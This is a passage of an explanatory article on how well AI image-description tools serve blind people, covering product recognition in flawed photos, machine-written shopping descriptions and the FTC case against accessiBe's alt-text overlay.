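Scores such as BLEU and ROUGE add up these overlaps, so they would rank the peaches caption far above the pears caption. Some scores give rarer words more weight, which helps a little, but the fruit is still one word among ten. Others compare words by meaning instead of spelling, but pears and peaches are close in meaning too. A caption can also be compared directly with the picture, but Garg and colleagues point out that blur in the picture can distort that comparison.

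The human-written references used to score models also have faults. When *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) collected captions for 39,181 VizWiz photos, its instructions discouraged crowdworkers from copying out text and allowed them to summarise it. A summary is likely to leave out the brand and flavour. Crowdworkers also guess, and a model that made the same guess would score well. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024) reprints a question about the brand of a pair of shoes, which some crowdworkers answered with Keds and others with Vans. An expert replied that the photo was too blurry to tell.

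Garg and colleagues marked all 7,436 captions by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety. They allowed small spelling mistakes but not errors that changed the meaning, such as reporting a 12-ounce can as a 12-pack. Before dividing up the work, the four researchers all marked the same 200 captions. Their agreement was 0.859, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

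### Clear photos and flawed ones

The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and the Allen Institute for AI's Molmo 72B. They picked GPT-4.1 because Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used models of that generation. They included open models because people can run them on their own computers without sending their photos to a company.

| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
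|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blurred, badly framed and rotated | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

GPT-4.1 made 11 mistakes on 729 clear photos. The models could therefore recognize the products, and their failures came from flaws in the photos. People most worried about data privacy are worst off, because the models they could run at home failed on more than half of the flawed photos.

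A caption could fail this test without containing anything false. Llama lost a mark for calling a blurred box of Chewy Lemonhead & Friends "Lemon Head" candy, which would bother few people. Gemini lost the same mark for describing a blurred can of kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label. The percentages count both failures equally, so they overstate how often a user would hear something untrue. The Cornell team's scoring of first descriptions had the opposite bias because it did not penalise omissions.

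When part of a label was missing, the models often filled in something that fit the rest. In one photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, "Zero" was visible but "Sprite" was cut off. GPT-4.1 identified it as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models identified it as Pepsi. The four models identified a badly framed box of Corn Pops as corn flakes, Cap'n Crunch, macaroni and cheese, and coffee creamer.

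Small changes in the camera's aim could greatly affect accuracy. All four models failed on a blurred, sideways box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the M outside the frame. Two read the name as "Aucinex". The other two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, got the name right but left out "maximum strength", which a buyer would want to know. When the camera was moved slightly so that the whole M was in view, three of the four models got everything right.

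The team instructed the models not to mention blur or say that an object was only partly visible. This may have made the results worse, because a model could not easily warn that a photo was poor. An app that allows such warnings could do better on the same pictures by asking the user for another photo.

Curved cans and bottles did not significantly reduce accuracy, even though a 2021 test found that apps recognised only 13% of the words on them. That test counted every word, whereas a product can be named from just a logo, a picture and a few large words. Garg and colleagues could not reliably mark expiry dates or ingredient lists, so their percentages don't apply to doses or allergy warnings in small print.

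### What an 88% cut in the odds means

Flaws often occur together, so the percentages in the table can't show how much each one costs. The team separated them with a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how several conditions affect the chance of a yes-or-no result. The method works with odds, here the number of correct captions for each incorrect one. For GPT-4.1, and a product without a large panel of text or a rounded label, the effect of blur alone is:

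log(odds of a correct caption) = 3.64 − 2.14 × blur

A photo counts as blurred if at least two of the five crowdworkers reported blur. Without blur, the odds of a correct caption are e^3.64, or about 38 to 1, which means 97% are correct. Blur multiplies the odds by e^−2.14, or about 0.12, which is the 88% reduction in odds that the team reports. This leaves odds of about 4.5 to 1, or 82% correct.

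The 88% is a fall in the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy falls by 15 percentage points, and the errors users have to deal with rise from about 3 in 100 to 18 in 100. A similar fall in the odds lowers accuracy more for a weaker model. Llama's accuracy, for example, falls from 87% on clear photos to 49% on blurred ones.

Bad framing cuts the odds of a correct identification by 84.5% and rotation by 79.5%. If blur and bad framing acted independently, GPT-4.1 would be right on about 41% of photos with both, but the fitted figure is about 70%. The team attributes this to further damage mattering less once a picture is bad enough. The choice of photos may also have contributed, since the test included photos with two flaws only if a person could still recognise the product.

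### A household of 100 items

If someone photographs 100 household items, 60 well and 40 badly, and GPT-4.1 does as well as it did in the test, it would correctly caption about 59 of the good photos (60 × 0.985) and about 30 of the bad ones (40 × 0.749). About 11 items would get a wrong or incomplete name, 10 of them from bad photos. The total would be about 14 with Gemini and about 31 with Llama.

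The split between good and bad photos is invented. The test can't show the real split because the team chose only photos that were clearly good or clearly flawed.

Someone who doesn't know which photos came out badly would have to check all 100 items to find the 11 wrong or incomplete names. With a reliable warning about bad photos, they could find 10 of them by checking 40 items. If they retook those 40 photos and half came out well, the number of wrong or incomplete names would drop to about six.

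### Getting a better photo

Two thirds of the respondents who answered said that taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a description, and most needed two or three attempts. Seeing AI beeps as an object or barcode comes into view, which 14 people praised and 27 viewed negatively or with mixed feelings. One called it "a game of hot and cold". Be My AI comments on a photo after the user has taken it, and respondents complained that it didn't explain how to fix problems with the photo. "Many of us have been blind since birth," one wrote, "and how to deal with photos completely escapes us." Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they knew why a photo had failed.

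More precise guidance before a photo is taken seems possible. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (2026) describes a prototype for blind people who photograph things they want to sell. Ten times a second, the software locates the item and announces its position on a three-by-three grid, and the user taps when it is in the middle. In photos by four blind or low-vision people, the item was on average 46 pixels off centre, compared with 123 using Seeing AI and 127 using the iPad's own camera. Centring only improves framing, however, and blur hurt GPT-4.1's performance more than poor framing did.

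Following guidance on taking photos also takes the most effort for people who find photography hardest. Some survey respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to keep the camera still or turn it precisely, and some mentioned having to control their breathing. For this reason, Garg and colleagues want developers to make models that cope with poor photos before asking users to take better ones.

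### Training on poor photos

One way to do that is to train a model on clear photos that have been blurred, cropped or rotated by computer. Garg and colleagues suggest starting with their 729 clear photos and checking progress on their flawed ones, because artificial blur may not resemble real blur.

In *Deep Learning–Driven Glaucoma Medication Bottle Recognition*, Spina, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognize eight kinds of eye drops. They used more than 21,000 images, including blurred, tilted, darkened and brightened copies, and built the model into a phone app that tries to read the label first. They asked 41 glaucoma patients with poor sight to name six bottles each, three without the app and three with it. The patients named 27.6% of the bottles correctly without the app and 99.2% (122 of 123) with it.

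Choosing among eight bottles is much easier for a model than identifying any product in a supermarket. The patients also always used the app second, and the study compared it with their own eyesight instead of another app. Still, a person who takes the same few medicines every day doesn't need a model that recognises other products.

Training a model to read small print in a poor image is harder. *Hawkeye* (2026) presents a small model trained to read illegible text and shows its transcript of a nutrition panel, photographed at low resolution with smart glasses. The ordinary version of the model stopped after the calorie line, while Hawkeye produced the whole panel. But Hawkeye's transcript lists 35 grams of carbohydrate in a 20-gram serving, so at least one number must be wrong. The incomplete transcript would be better for a listener with diabetes, who may rely on the carbohydrate figure.

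Training a model on blind people's questions, or just showing it such questions, could reduce omissions, the respondents' most frequent complaint. *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People* (Gonzalez Penuela, 2025) tested a system that looks up what people asked about similar pictures and has the model cover those points. Its descriptions answered the user's actual question in 70 of 92 cases, but three reviewers preferred them to ordinary descriptions in only 50, slightly more than half. Garg and colleagues also propose that a model should leave out only the parts of a caption it is unsure of.

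### Barcodes and talking labels

Some people already scan barcodes to check an app's answer, but the barcode can be hard to find. Respondents described turning a package round and round in front of the camera, and small adjustments were hard for people with unsteady hands.

Pharmacies can put talking labels on prescription medicines, so patients don't have to identify them from photographs. Some of the respondents use ScripTalk, a label with a radio chip inside. The patient places the bottle on or near a reader, which speaks the drug's name, the dose and the instructions. ScripTalk doesn't use a camera or a vision-language model, so the information is as accurate as what the pharmacy entered.

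Little research has tested whether such aids prevent harm. Habibullah, AlHammoud and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to improve the safe and effective use of medicines*, searched more than 2,000 records and found seven studies that met their criteria. One used five years of past records of American veterans and found that ScripTalk alone did not significantly reduce hospital stays. Veterans who also used a pillbox averaged 1.46 stays, against 2.14 for those who used ScripTalk without one, but people who organise their pills may be more careful anyway. In another study, 100 braille readers in India received prescriptions in braille. The share who took their medicine without help rose from 21% to 93%, and mistakes fell from 46% to 5%. Braille prescriptions don't help the many blind people who don't read braille.

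Research on AI that recognises medicines has the same gap. The review *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety* found that studies measured how well the software recognised a medicine, but not what happened to patients or whether they kept using the software.

### Newer models

OpenAI and Google have released several generations of models since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but nobody appears to have published the newer models' results on these photos, even though Garg and colleagues made the dataset available.

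Poor images still cause trouble in tests on other kinds of pictures. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* rotated scientific figures and found that the quality of descriptions from eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell by 19.4 points on average. Rotation may be the easiest flaw to correct without the user's help, since an app could try a photo in all four orientations.

Newer models also seem to handle unreadable pictures more sensibly. In examples Liu and colleagues give from videos for blind users, someone asked how long a washing machine had left to run. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro either read out the time or told the user how to move the camera to make the display legible.

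Accuracy can be very high when a sighted person aims the camera. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, pharmacists wore smart glasses during simulated interviews about patients' medicines, and Google's Gemini recorded 98% of 2,160 details correctly, compared with 81% from the audio alone. The pharmacists could see where they were pointing the glasses, and the conversation supplied many of the details.

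The closest test to product identification is *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which showed models pictures of shop shelves and asked for the letter next to a named product. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-Flash chose the right letter 93% to 94% of the time when the shelf faced the camera, and 85% to 92% when the picture showed it at an angle. The models were given the product's name, which is what someone holding an unknown can needs to find out.

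## Describing products in online shops

A blind person with an unknown can at home could shake it, scan its barcode or open it, but an online shopper has only the page. Shops assume that customers can see the photographs, so their listings often leave out what the photographs show, which is the information a blind customer needs.

### What the listing leaves out

The problem is clearest with clothes because so much about them is visual. For *The Barriers to Online Clothing Websites for Visually Impaired People* (2023), Alluqmani, Harvey and Zhang studied 17 people in the UK, most of them blind. Ten shared their screens while choosing a three-piece party outfit on Amazon, and 14 gave longer interviews (seven did both).

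When participants complained about colour, it was mostly about vague or fanciful names. "Champagne" and "sapphire" meant little to them, and plain "blue" gave no idea of the shade. A listing that says "blue and white" doesn't tell the shopper whether the garment has stripes, spots or flowers, or which colour covers more of it. Descriptions of printed pictures were worse. One man chose a T-shirt described as "Take this with you on your summer holiday", when he wanted to hear something like a camper van in a green field. A woman who has been blind from birth said that even "heart-printed" didn't tell her where on the top the heart was.

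Listings also gave few details about cut and scale, such as sleeve length, pocket size or how loosely a garment fits. Shoppers could not tell from "one size" whom a garment would fit. Fastenings mattered to one woman, who wanted pockets that close so that her phone, money and keys would be safe outside.

The photo may be the only evidence of what a buyer of second-hand goods will get. For *LLM-Driven Optimization of HTML Structure to Support Screen Reader Navigation* (2025), Yu, Ryskeldiev and colleagues interviewed six American screen reader users. One said that he couldn't judge the condition of items on eBay because "it's all about images".

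Shoppers fill some of these gaps from customer reviews. Most of the people Alluqmani and colleagues observed on Amazon read the reviews before choosing an item and trusted them more than the seller's description. One woman relied on reviewers who called a blouse and a cardigan formal, although the sellers had described the blouse as "casual" and the cardigan as "beach" wear.

### BrowseWithMe

*BrowseWithMe* (Stangl, Kothari and colleagues, 2018) describes an early shopping assistant that supplied the missing details when shoppers asked for them by voice or keyboard. The researchers first interviewed eight people, four blind and four with low vision. One complaint was that a screen reader reads a product page from top to bottom, so a shopper who wants the price has to listen to everything before it.

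BrowseWithMe worked on three clothing sites: ASOS, H&M and Forever 21. A simple program found the price, material and product details in the page's code. A neural network trained on 9,000 labelled images then marked which parts of the photo showed each of ten kinds of item, including tops, skirts, shoes, bags and sunglasses. To name an item's colour, the software averaged its pixels and picked the nearest name from a list that included "brick red" and "lipstick red".

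The user could say "price", "material", "details" or "color", or ask for the whole outfit with "describe outfit". The command "skirt color" gave the skirt's colour and, for people with some sight, enlarged the skirt on screen to three times its size. All eight interviewees learned the commands on two practice pages and then got information from six more without help. They also wanted information the system couldn't give. One asked for patterns, necklines, skirt lengths and slits, and another wanted to ask whether a garment had pockets.

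The software could not handle patterns because it named colours by averaging pixels. If a top has navy and white stripes of equal width, the average is a greyish lilac that appears nowhere on the top. Averaging also caused errors on plain clothes, such as labelling a white top pale grey. The software sometimes mistook skirts for dresses as well.

To measure accuracy, Stangl and colleagues gave sighted online workers a description and five photos and asked them to pick the matching photo. Ten workers judged each description, and the test covered 30 products. With BrowseWithMe's descriptions, the median share of workers who chose correctly was 80%, compared with 60% for the shops' own alt text, or the product title where a photo had no alt text. Guessing would have given 20%. The difference between the two kinds of description was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

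The test is too weak to support the researchers' suggestion that shopping is a field where such software "can be trusted". A worker can pick out a white top from a description that says pale grey if the other four tops are black or red, but a shopper who wanted white would be misled. BrowseWithMe also listed everything the model was wearing, as in "black top, almost black bag, light peach skirt", so a worker could recognise the photo by the bag, which doesn't help someone buying the skirt.

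### Wayfair's AIDE

The American furniture retailer Wayfair built a prototype, AIDE (Automatic Image Description Engine), to describe the photos that customers attach to their reviews. Wayfair reasoned in *Bringing Review Content to Life For Blind and Low Vision Consumers* that official product photos already have text about colour, size and material around them, whereas a review photo shows the item in a customer's home and usually has alt text such as "customer image".

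Sreedhar, Tan and colleagues (2022) surveyed 54 people with visual impairments for *AIDE*. Missing alt text was the biggest challenge of shopping online for 48 of them (88.9%), and 53.7% always looked through reviews. In a follow-up study, seven blind and low-vision shoppers rated what a description of a review photo should contain. Colour scored highest at 4.8 out of 5, followed by the product's unique features at 4.71, while the setting of the room scored 3.75.

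AIDE then built each description in stages. Wayfair illustrates them with a review of a green couch.

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | The photo | living room, couch, table, pictures on the wall |
| Captioning | The detected objects and the photo | "a living room with a couch, table, and pictures on the wall" |
| Review parsing | "The mint green color is more pastel mint than the color shows" | green |
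| Writing | The caption and the keyword | "Photo may be: There is a green couch in the living room." |

The parser was a model trained to pick out words describing a product's colour, style, material and comfort. The writing stage used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could not process images. "Photo may be" is a fixed warning, similar to Facebook's "May be".

The example shows a weakness that Wayfair does not discuss. The reviewer was warning customers that the couch is paler than it looks on the site. AIDE reduced the warning to "green", which is less than the listing said. The colour in the description came from the review, not the photo, and GPT-3 had to assume that it belonged to the couch. If a customer wrote "I wish I had bought the green one" under a photo of a grey couch, the same procedure could describe the couch as green. A blind shopper would have no reason to doubt it, because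 the description would fit the review.

Two sighted reviewers each rated 75 descriptions. They judged 74% accurate, meaning that everything mentioned was in the photo and correctly described. The descriptions named an object that wasn't there in 16% of cases. If the reviewers rejected all of these, the other 10% must have described a real object wrongly. On average, the descriptions covered about 73% of the distinct items in a photo.

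If a couch has ten review photos and errors occur independently, the chance that at least one description mentions an object that isn't in the photo is about 83% (1 − 0.84¹⁰). Most of these errors may not matter, since a nonexistent lamp in a reviewer's living room is unlikely to affect whether someone buys the couch. Getting the couch's colour wrong would matter a great deal, but the accuracy figures count both errors alike.

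The reviewers preferred AIDE's description to the existing alt text 85% of the time. The existing text is usually "customer image", which is easy to improve on, so the roughly one case in seven where they preferred the old text may be more informative.

Eighteen blind and low-vision shoppers then tried AIDE. Fifteen were likely or very likely to recommend it to other blind people, and several said it would make them more independent. They were less enthusiastic about continuing to use the descriptions, at 3.5 out of 5. Wayfair tested only furniture and showed everyone the different versions in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the ratings. The shoppers also could not see whether the descriptions they rated were right.

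People who were born blind cared less about colour than people who had lost their sight later. A shop that writes one description for everybody will therefore give some customers more detail about colour than they want, or others too little. Shoppers who can ask questions get this detail only when they want it.

Participants also disliked descriptions that contradicted the review beside them, which Sreedhar and colleagues treat as a reason to combine the two sources. Combining them makes the page read more smoothly, but AIDE's last stage tends to remove contradictions, which are often the only sign a blind shopper gets that something is wrong.

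### What shops offer now

A current vision-language model could read the review and look at the photo together, so it would not need AIDE's separate stages. But large shops' alt text is still uneven. For *Leveraging Large Language Models for Alt-Text Evaluation in E-Commerce*, Leonardi, Manca and Paternò (2026) saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Etsy, Nike and the sports shop Decathlon in December 2025. Sixteen master's students rated the alt text of 157 images from these pages, giving 494 ratings with an average of 2.65 out of 5. The alt text for one pair of hiking boots was "*unspecified-8553119*".

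The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write new alt text from each image and the text around it. The students rated the new version higher in 45% of cases, the same in 37% and lower in 19%, with an average of 3.28. They knew which version the model had written. They could also see the photos, so blind shoppers might have rated the text differently. The students didn't agree closely with each other, scoring 0.31 for agreement out of a possible 1.

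For a pair of hiking boots, GPT-4o wrote "Quechua Men's MH100 Waterproof Mid Hiking Boots, black and blue, waterproof design", and a student gave it a score of 5. The description tells the shopper the colours, but the rest probably came from the page's text, since a photo can't show that a boot is waterproof. A screen reader user would therefore hear much of it twice. For a backpack, the student preferred the shop's "Red and gray backpack on a white background" to a version that began with the model name.

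The researchers found no evident hallucinations in the new alt text. They also asked GPT-4o to rate the shops' existing alt text, which may be more useful than writing new text. By the students' average ratings, 45 of the 157 images had inadequate alt text. The model identified 39 of these and wrongly rated five of the 112 adequate ones as inadequate. A shop could use it to find file names used as alt text and fix them first.

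Many shops already let software describe their products. In *The AI usage map for eCommerce*, a 2026 survey by accessiBe, 60.1% of brands used AI to generate alt text for their products, and 69.4% used it to write product descriptions. These percentages are only a rough guide, because accessiBe sells accessibility software. Amplience, which sells software for managing product images, offers to write alt text whenever a retailer uploads a picture, "without resource-intensive human intervention", according to its *Introducing Automatic Alt Text*.

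When software writes the listing, blind shoppers lose a text they could have compared with the picture's description. Singh (2025), in *A Multimodal, Multitask System for Generating E-Commerce Text Listings from Images*, trained a small model on about 14,200 listings for women's clothes in India. From one photo, the system first predicts attributes such as neckline and pattern, then uses them to write a title and description. This cut the share of descriptions with a contradiction from 12.7% to 7.1%, but Singh counted only contradictions of the model's own predictions, which were often wrong. If the model mistook a floral print for stripes and then wrote "striped", the description would count as consistent.

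A similar model without the prediction step wrote a polished listing for a pink and grey saree with an abstract print, but wrongly described it as having a floral print, a printed border and zari (metallic thread). Singh's own system produced clumsy, broken text for the same saree. He argues that the clumsy text is safer because a person checking the listings would notice it, while the polished listing might be published uncorrected. A single photo also can't show both the front and back of a garment, so a listing written from one photo will include guesses or leave out details.

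Four of the six people Yu and colleagues interviewed had used their own tools, such as ChatGPT or Be My Eyes, on shopping sites. They asked the AI to describe product photos, or gave it links and screenshots of two products and asked how they differed. One woman wouldn't let AI search Amazon for her, but once she had found a product herself, she used AI to confirm that it had the features she wanted.

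They were less enthusiastic about the assistants built into shops. One man said that a screen reader user with a virtual assistant open in the same window doesn't notice when new messages arrive. Others worried about reliability and preferred to stay in control of their browsing. An assistant that uses only the listing would also be unable to describe a pattern the listing leaves out, and would repeat a colour the listing gets wrong.

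### When the listing and the description disagree

A shop may list a blouse as navy while an app given only the photo describes it as black, so the shopper may not know which description to believe.

When a shop lists a blouse as navy and the software describes it as black, which is more likely to be right depends on how often each source makes that mistake. Navy and black look alike in many photos, so software will confuse them fairly often. In an invented example, a shop lists 1,000 blouses as navy, of which 20 are really black. The software calls 18 of those 20 black, but it also calls 98 of the 980 navy ones black, so the listing is right in 98 of the 116 disagreements.

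Suppose 1,000 dresses are listed as white with black flowers, but five are really black with red flowers. Software rarely confuses the two, so assume it describes all five correctly and wrongly describes only one of the other 995 as black with red flowers.

| Listing says | Description says | Conflicts where the listing is wrong | Conflicts where the description is wrong | Chance that the listing is wrong |
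|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy | Black | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| White with black flowers | Black with red flowers | 5 | 1 | 83% |

The shopper should believe the listing about the blouse and the description about the dress. Even for the blouse, the conflict between the two raises the chance that the listing is wrong from 2% to 16%, which may be reason enough to check when the blouse has to match a navy suit.

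The calculation assumes that the app has not read the listing. Many newer systems use the page's text, and in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024), 12 blind and low-vision people rated one such system's descriptions as more relevant and more plausible than ones written without that text. But if a system has read "navy" in the listing and then describes the blouse as navy, its description adds little evidence about the colour. A shopper can get a second opinion on the colour by sending the app a screenshot of the photo alone. BrowseWithMe took "details" from the listing and "color" from the photo, so a user who asked for both could hear them conflict.

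Both sources could also be wrong about the colour of the blouse that arrives. The photo may show another colour of the same product, or the lighting may have changed the shade. A review from someone who has the blouse is better evidence, since the reviewer saw what the shop sent. If the model in the photo is wearing black trousers, the shopper can also ask the app whether the blouse is the same colour as the trousers, because the lighting will have affected both.

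### What a wrong description costs

The best-documented losses come from sellers' own text. One woman in Alluqmani and colleagues' study bought a dress described as white with black flowers and received a black one with red flowers. She also ordered fleece yoga bottoms because they were listed as having zip pockets, but they came with open ones. It isn't known whether a person or a program wrote either listing. Amazon's many outside sellers may explain some of the mistakes, and the researchers suspect that some sellers deliberately mislabel products to attract more buyers.

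Buyers can feel a missing zip as soon as they open the parcel, but a blind person who lives alone might wear a dress in the wrong colour for weeks before someone mentioned it. By then, the shop might refuse a return. Such a delay is plausible, but none of these studies recorded one.

Satheesh (2025), in *Enhancing Web Accessibility for Blind and Low Vision Users*, found that when shoppers can't learn a product's colour because the description is missing, they often leave without buying, or put the item in their basket until a friend can look at it with them. One man told Alluqmani and colleagues that he could call anyone for help with buying food but wanted someone he trusted for clothes. A relative can also tell the shopper that a top looks like one they already own, which they couldn't learn from a general description.

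Others avoid the risk by narrowing their choices. Most participants in that study kept to plain clothes in dark "safe colours", mainly black, because they expected these to go with everything. Some stayed with websites they already knew. These habits protect people from wrong descriptions, but they might miss clothes they would have liked better.

Researchers have documented errors in machine-written product descriptions, but not how those errors affect shoppers. Wayfair's reviewers counted mentions of absent objects, and Singh published the false saree listing, but neither study followed a customer who bought something relying on a wrong description. The people who tested BrowseWithMe looked at clothes without buying any. Wrong purchases are still likely, because a false "zip closure" misleads a shopper whether a person or a program wrote it. Singh's more careful system added that phrase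 to the description of a sweatshirt whose original listing mentioned no zip.

The American Foundation for the Blind also warns that companies that automate alt text may stop checking it by hand and give users no way to report mistakes. The woman with the fleece bottoms could at least have told other shoppers about the pockets in a review.

For now, distrust limits how much shoppers lose when descriptions are wrong. One participant in Alluqmani and colleagues' study, a keen early adopter of technology, said he would at first use an automated system only for everyday and holiday clothes, and would spend at most £23 on an item.

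## Automatic alt text on websites and the FTC case against accessiBe

Like online shops, schools, restaurants and village halls can publish automatic alt text, using software that fills in missing descriptions for a few hundred dollars a year. One seller, accessiBe, advertised that it would make any website meet the international accessibility standard within 48 hours, and promised accurate image descriptions as part of the service. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against false advertising, made the company pay $1 million over its claims.

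### How the words get onto the page

A website owner can generate alt text while preparing a page. The publishing tool sends each uploaded picture to a model and puts the reply in the alt text field, where an editor can correct it before the page goes live. BOIA, an accessibility firm, estimates that writing alt text by hand takes 10 to 30 seconds per picture. At that rate, a shop with 5,000 pictures would need about 14 to 42 hours. An editor who checks the software's suggestions still has to look at every picture, so much of the time saved comes from skipping that check.

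An overlay is a program that changes a page after it has loaded. The owner adds one line to the site's code, and the line fetches a script that edits the page inside each visitor's browser. On the village hall's home page, the result might look like this:

```html
<!-- What the hall's website stores -->
<script src="overlay.js"></script>
<a href="booking.html"><img src="IMG_4471.jpg"></a>

<!-- What the visitor's browser holds once the script has run -->
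<a href="booking.html"><img src="IMG_4471.jpg" alt="Green door on a stone building"></a>
```

The script doesn't change the stored page, so if the script fails to load or the hall stops paying for it, the picture has no alt text again. The hall's volunteers edit the stored page, so they may never see the alt text that blind visitors hear.

Readers can also get a description without the website owner's help. Google Chrome can describe unlabelled images for screen reader users, JAWS has Picture Smart AI, and volunteers have written add-ons for NVDA. For *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, Ananya Gubbi Mohanbabu and Amy Pavel asked 12 blind and low-vision people about such software. With many apps, participants first had to download the picture, which is tedious with a screen reader and sometimes impossible. Participants guessed that 30% of online images have alt text and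 that at most a fifth of that text is adequate, which would mean that at most 6% of images have an adequate description.

These routes differ in who knows why the image is there and who deals with the consequences of a mistake.

| Source of the text | Who knows the image's purpose | Who can check it against the picture | Who answers for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing tool, with review | The editor | The editor, before publication | The site's owner |
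| Publishing tool without review, or an overlay | The owner, who doesn't pass it on | Any sighted employee, though nobody has to | The owner, who may blame the supplier |
| Browser or screen reader | The reader, if the page makes it clear | Usually nobody, unless the reader finds a sighted helper | In practice, the reader who relied on it |

Software can sometimes work out an image's purpose without AI. The HTML standard advises that when a publishing tool finds an image alone inside a link, it should look up the title of the linked page. For the hall's photograph, that would produce something like "Book the hall", which is more useful there than a description of the door.

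### What WCAG 1.1.1 requires

W3C publishes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of testable requirements called success criteria. Each criterion has a level. A is the most basic, AA is the one most laws adopt, and AAA is the most demanding. Criterion 1.1.1, at Level A, requires a picture or other non-text item to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". Decorative pictures are exempt if screen readers can skip them, and a CAPTCHA needs text that explains what it is without giving away the answer.

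The test applies to the alt text itself, whether a person or a program wrote it. On the hall's home page, "Green door up three steps" is accurate but still fails, because the picture's purpose is to take people to the booking form. Unreviewed machine text can therefore meet the criterion for a given image, but an owner who hasn't looked at the text has no grounds for saying that it does. Running a second program over the site won't establish this either. The FTC's *Complaint* against accessiBe cites W3C and the university institute behind WebAIM's checker for the view that no automated tool alone can decide whether a site meets the standard.

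A single failure at Level A also means that the site does not conform. If software gets 95% of descriptions right and its errors are independent, a page with 20 meaningful pictures would have one bad description on average, and about 64% of such pages would have at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64).

Decorative and scientific images are harder than others for AI to handle. Accessible Web's *What are the drawbacks of using AI to create alt text?* warns that AI has trouble telling decorative images from meaningful ones, so it adds descriptions to images that screen readers should skip. Cardia, Angileri and colleagues (2026), in *Human vs LLM-Generated Alt Text for STEM Image Accessibility*, found that models wrote fluent descriptions of scientific images but often lost the formal meaning and structure that people's descriptions kept. In the same study, automatic scoring caught only some of the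 errors that matter to screen reader users.

### Who has to comply

American law treats public bodies and private businesses differently. In April 2024 the Justice Department issued a rule under Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) that requires state and local governments' websites and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at Level AA. The rule includes sites and apps that contractors run for them, with exceptions for material such as archived pages. As issued, it gave governments serving 50,000 or more people until 24 April 2026, and smaller ones and special districts until 26 April 2027. The department can revise these deadlines, so public bodies may need to check which date applies to them.

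The rule does not cover private businesses. The ADA forbids them to discriminate but sets no technical standard for their websites, so when blind customers sue, their lawyers judge the sites by WCAG. Plaintiffs filed over 3,000 website accessibility suits in federal court in 2025, according to a law firm's blog post (Egan, 2026). Fear of such a suit is one reason small businesses buy overlays.

The European Accessibility Act covers more of the private sector. Since 28 June 2025, it has applied to a list of consumer products and services, including online shops, consumer banking, e-books, smartphones and ticket machines. Companies outside the EU must comply if they sell these to consumers there. Service providers with fewer than ten staff are exempt if their annual turnover or balance sheet is no more than €2 million. Some equipment and contracts from before 28 June 2025 have until 2030. The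 act describes the results that products and services must achieve and doesn't cite WCAG, but the European technical standard that companies use to show compliance includes WCAG's Level AA criteria.

Neither regime bans automatic alt text. A city or a shop that publishes it is responsible for whether it works.

### What accessiBe promised

accessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018, sold an overlay called accessWidget. Most customers paid $490 a year, the price for a site of under 1,000 pages. According to the FTC, the company advertised that a control panel with settings for fonts, spacing and contrast would immediately meet 30% of WCAG's requirements. An AI process would then meet the other 70% within 48 hours and rescan the site every day to deal with new material. In a promotional video, the company said that the software would "automatically provide accurate alternative text description for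 images", without any manual work by the customer.

Automatic alt text appeals to small businesses because a one-off purchase also covers pictures they add later. But the software writes the descriptions without input from the person who knows what the pictures are for.

Some praise for accessWidget came from articles that looked independent. The FTC alleged that accessiBe paid $1,900 for a 2020 review on the site Webdesigner Depot and approved it before publication. The review said that a customer's website would be compliant after 48 hours. After readers complained, the site added a small-print note at the end disclosing that it had published the piece in partnership with accessiBe. accessiBe paid $850 for another article, on uxplanet.org. The company had also hired a marketing firm to produce similar reviews and push criticism lower in Google's results.

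### What the FTC said it found

Several of the alleged failures concerned images. On some sites that used accessWidget, whole gallery pages had no alt text, and a site selling e-books hid its featured titles from screen readers. Other pictures had text that was useless or false:

| What the picture showed | Alt text that a screen reader would read |
|---|---|
| Filet mignon and bison filets | "Brown bread on white ceramic plate", or "gluten-free item" |
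| Lemon-Dijon chicken with asparagus and grilled lemon, on a white plate | "cooked food on green ceramic plate" |
| Various | "Untitled design 30t212927", "img_4534 scaled" |

Someone who hears a file name can at least tell that a description is missing. "Brown bread" is a plausible item on a restaurant's menu, so a diner looking for steak would skip it.

The complaint does not show how often this happened. It refers to "a number of websites" without giving the number of sites tested or the share of images with errors. It also doesn't separate text the software wrote from text already on the site. The file names were probably there beforehand, in which case the software failed to replace them, but "cooked food on green ceramic plate" reads like a model's work.

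The company's own tests are stronger evidence. The FTC alleged that accessiBe's testers had checked sites by hand and found errors on nearly all of them, including inaccurate alt text. The errors also involved menus, tables and labels, so the sites with errors did not necessarily all have bad alt text. But a single error at Level A or AA was enough to contradict the advertising, and the company could have learned of these errors from its own staff.

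The product's limits were also hard for customers to find. accessWidget did not fix PDFs, audio or video unless the customer bought further services, and it could not change pages on another company's site. A blind shopper might therefore be able to use a store's own pages but be unable to pay if the checkout was on another company's site.

### The order and the company's answer

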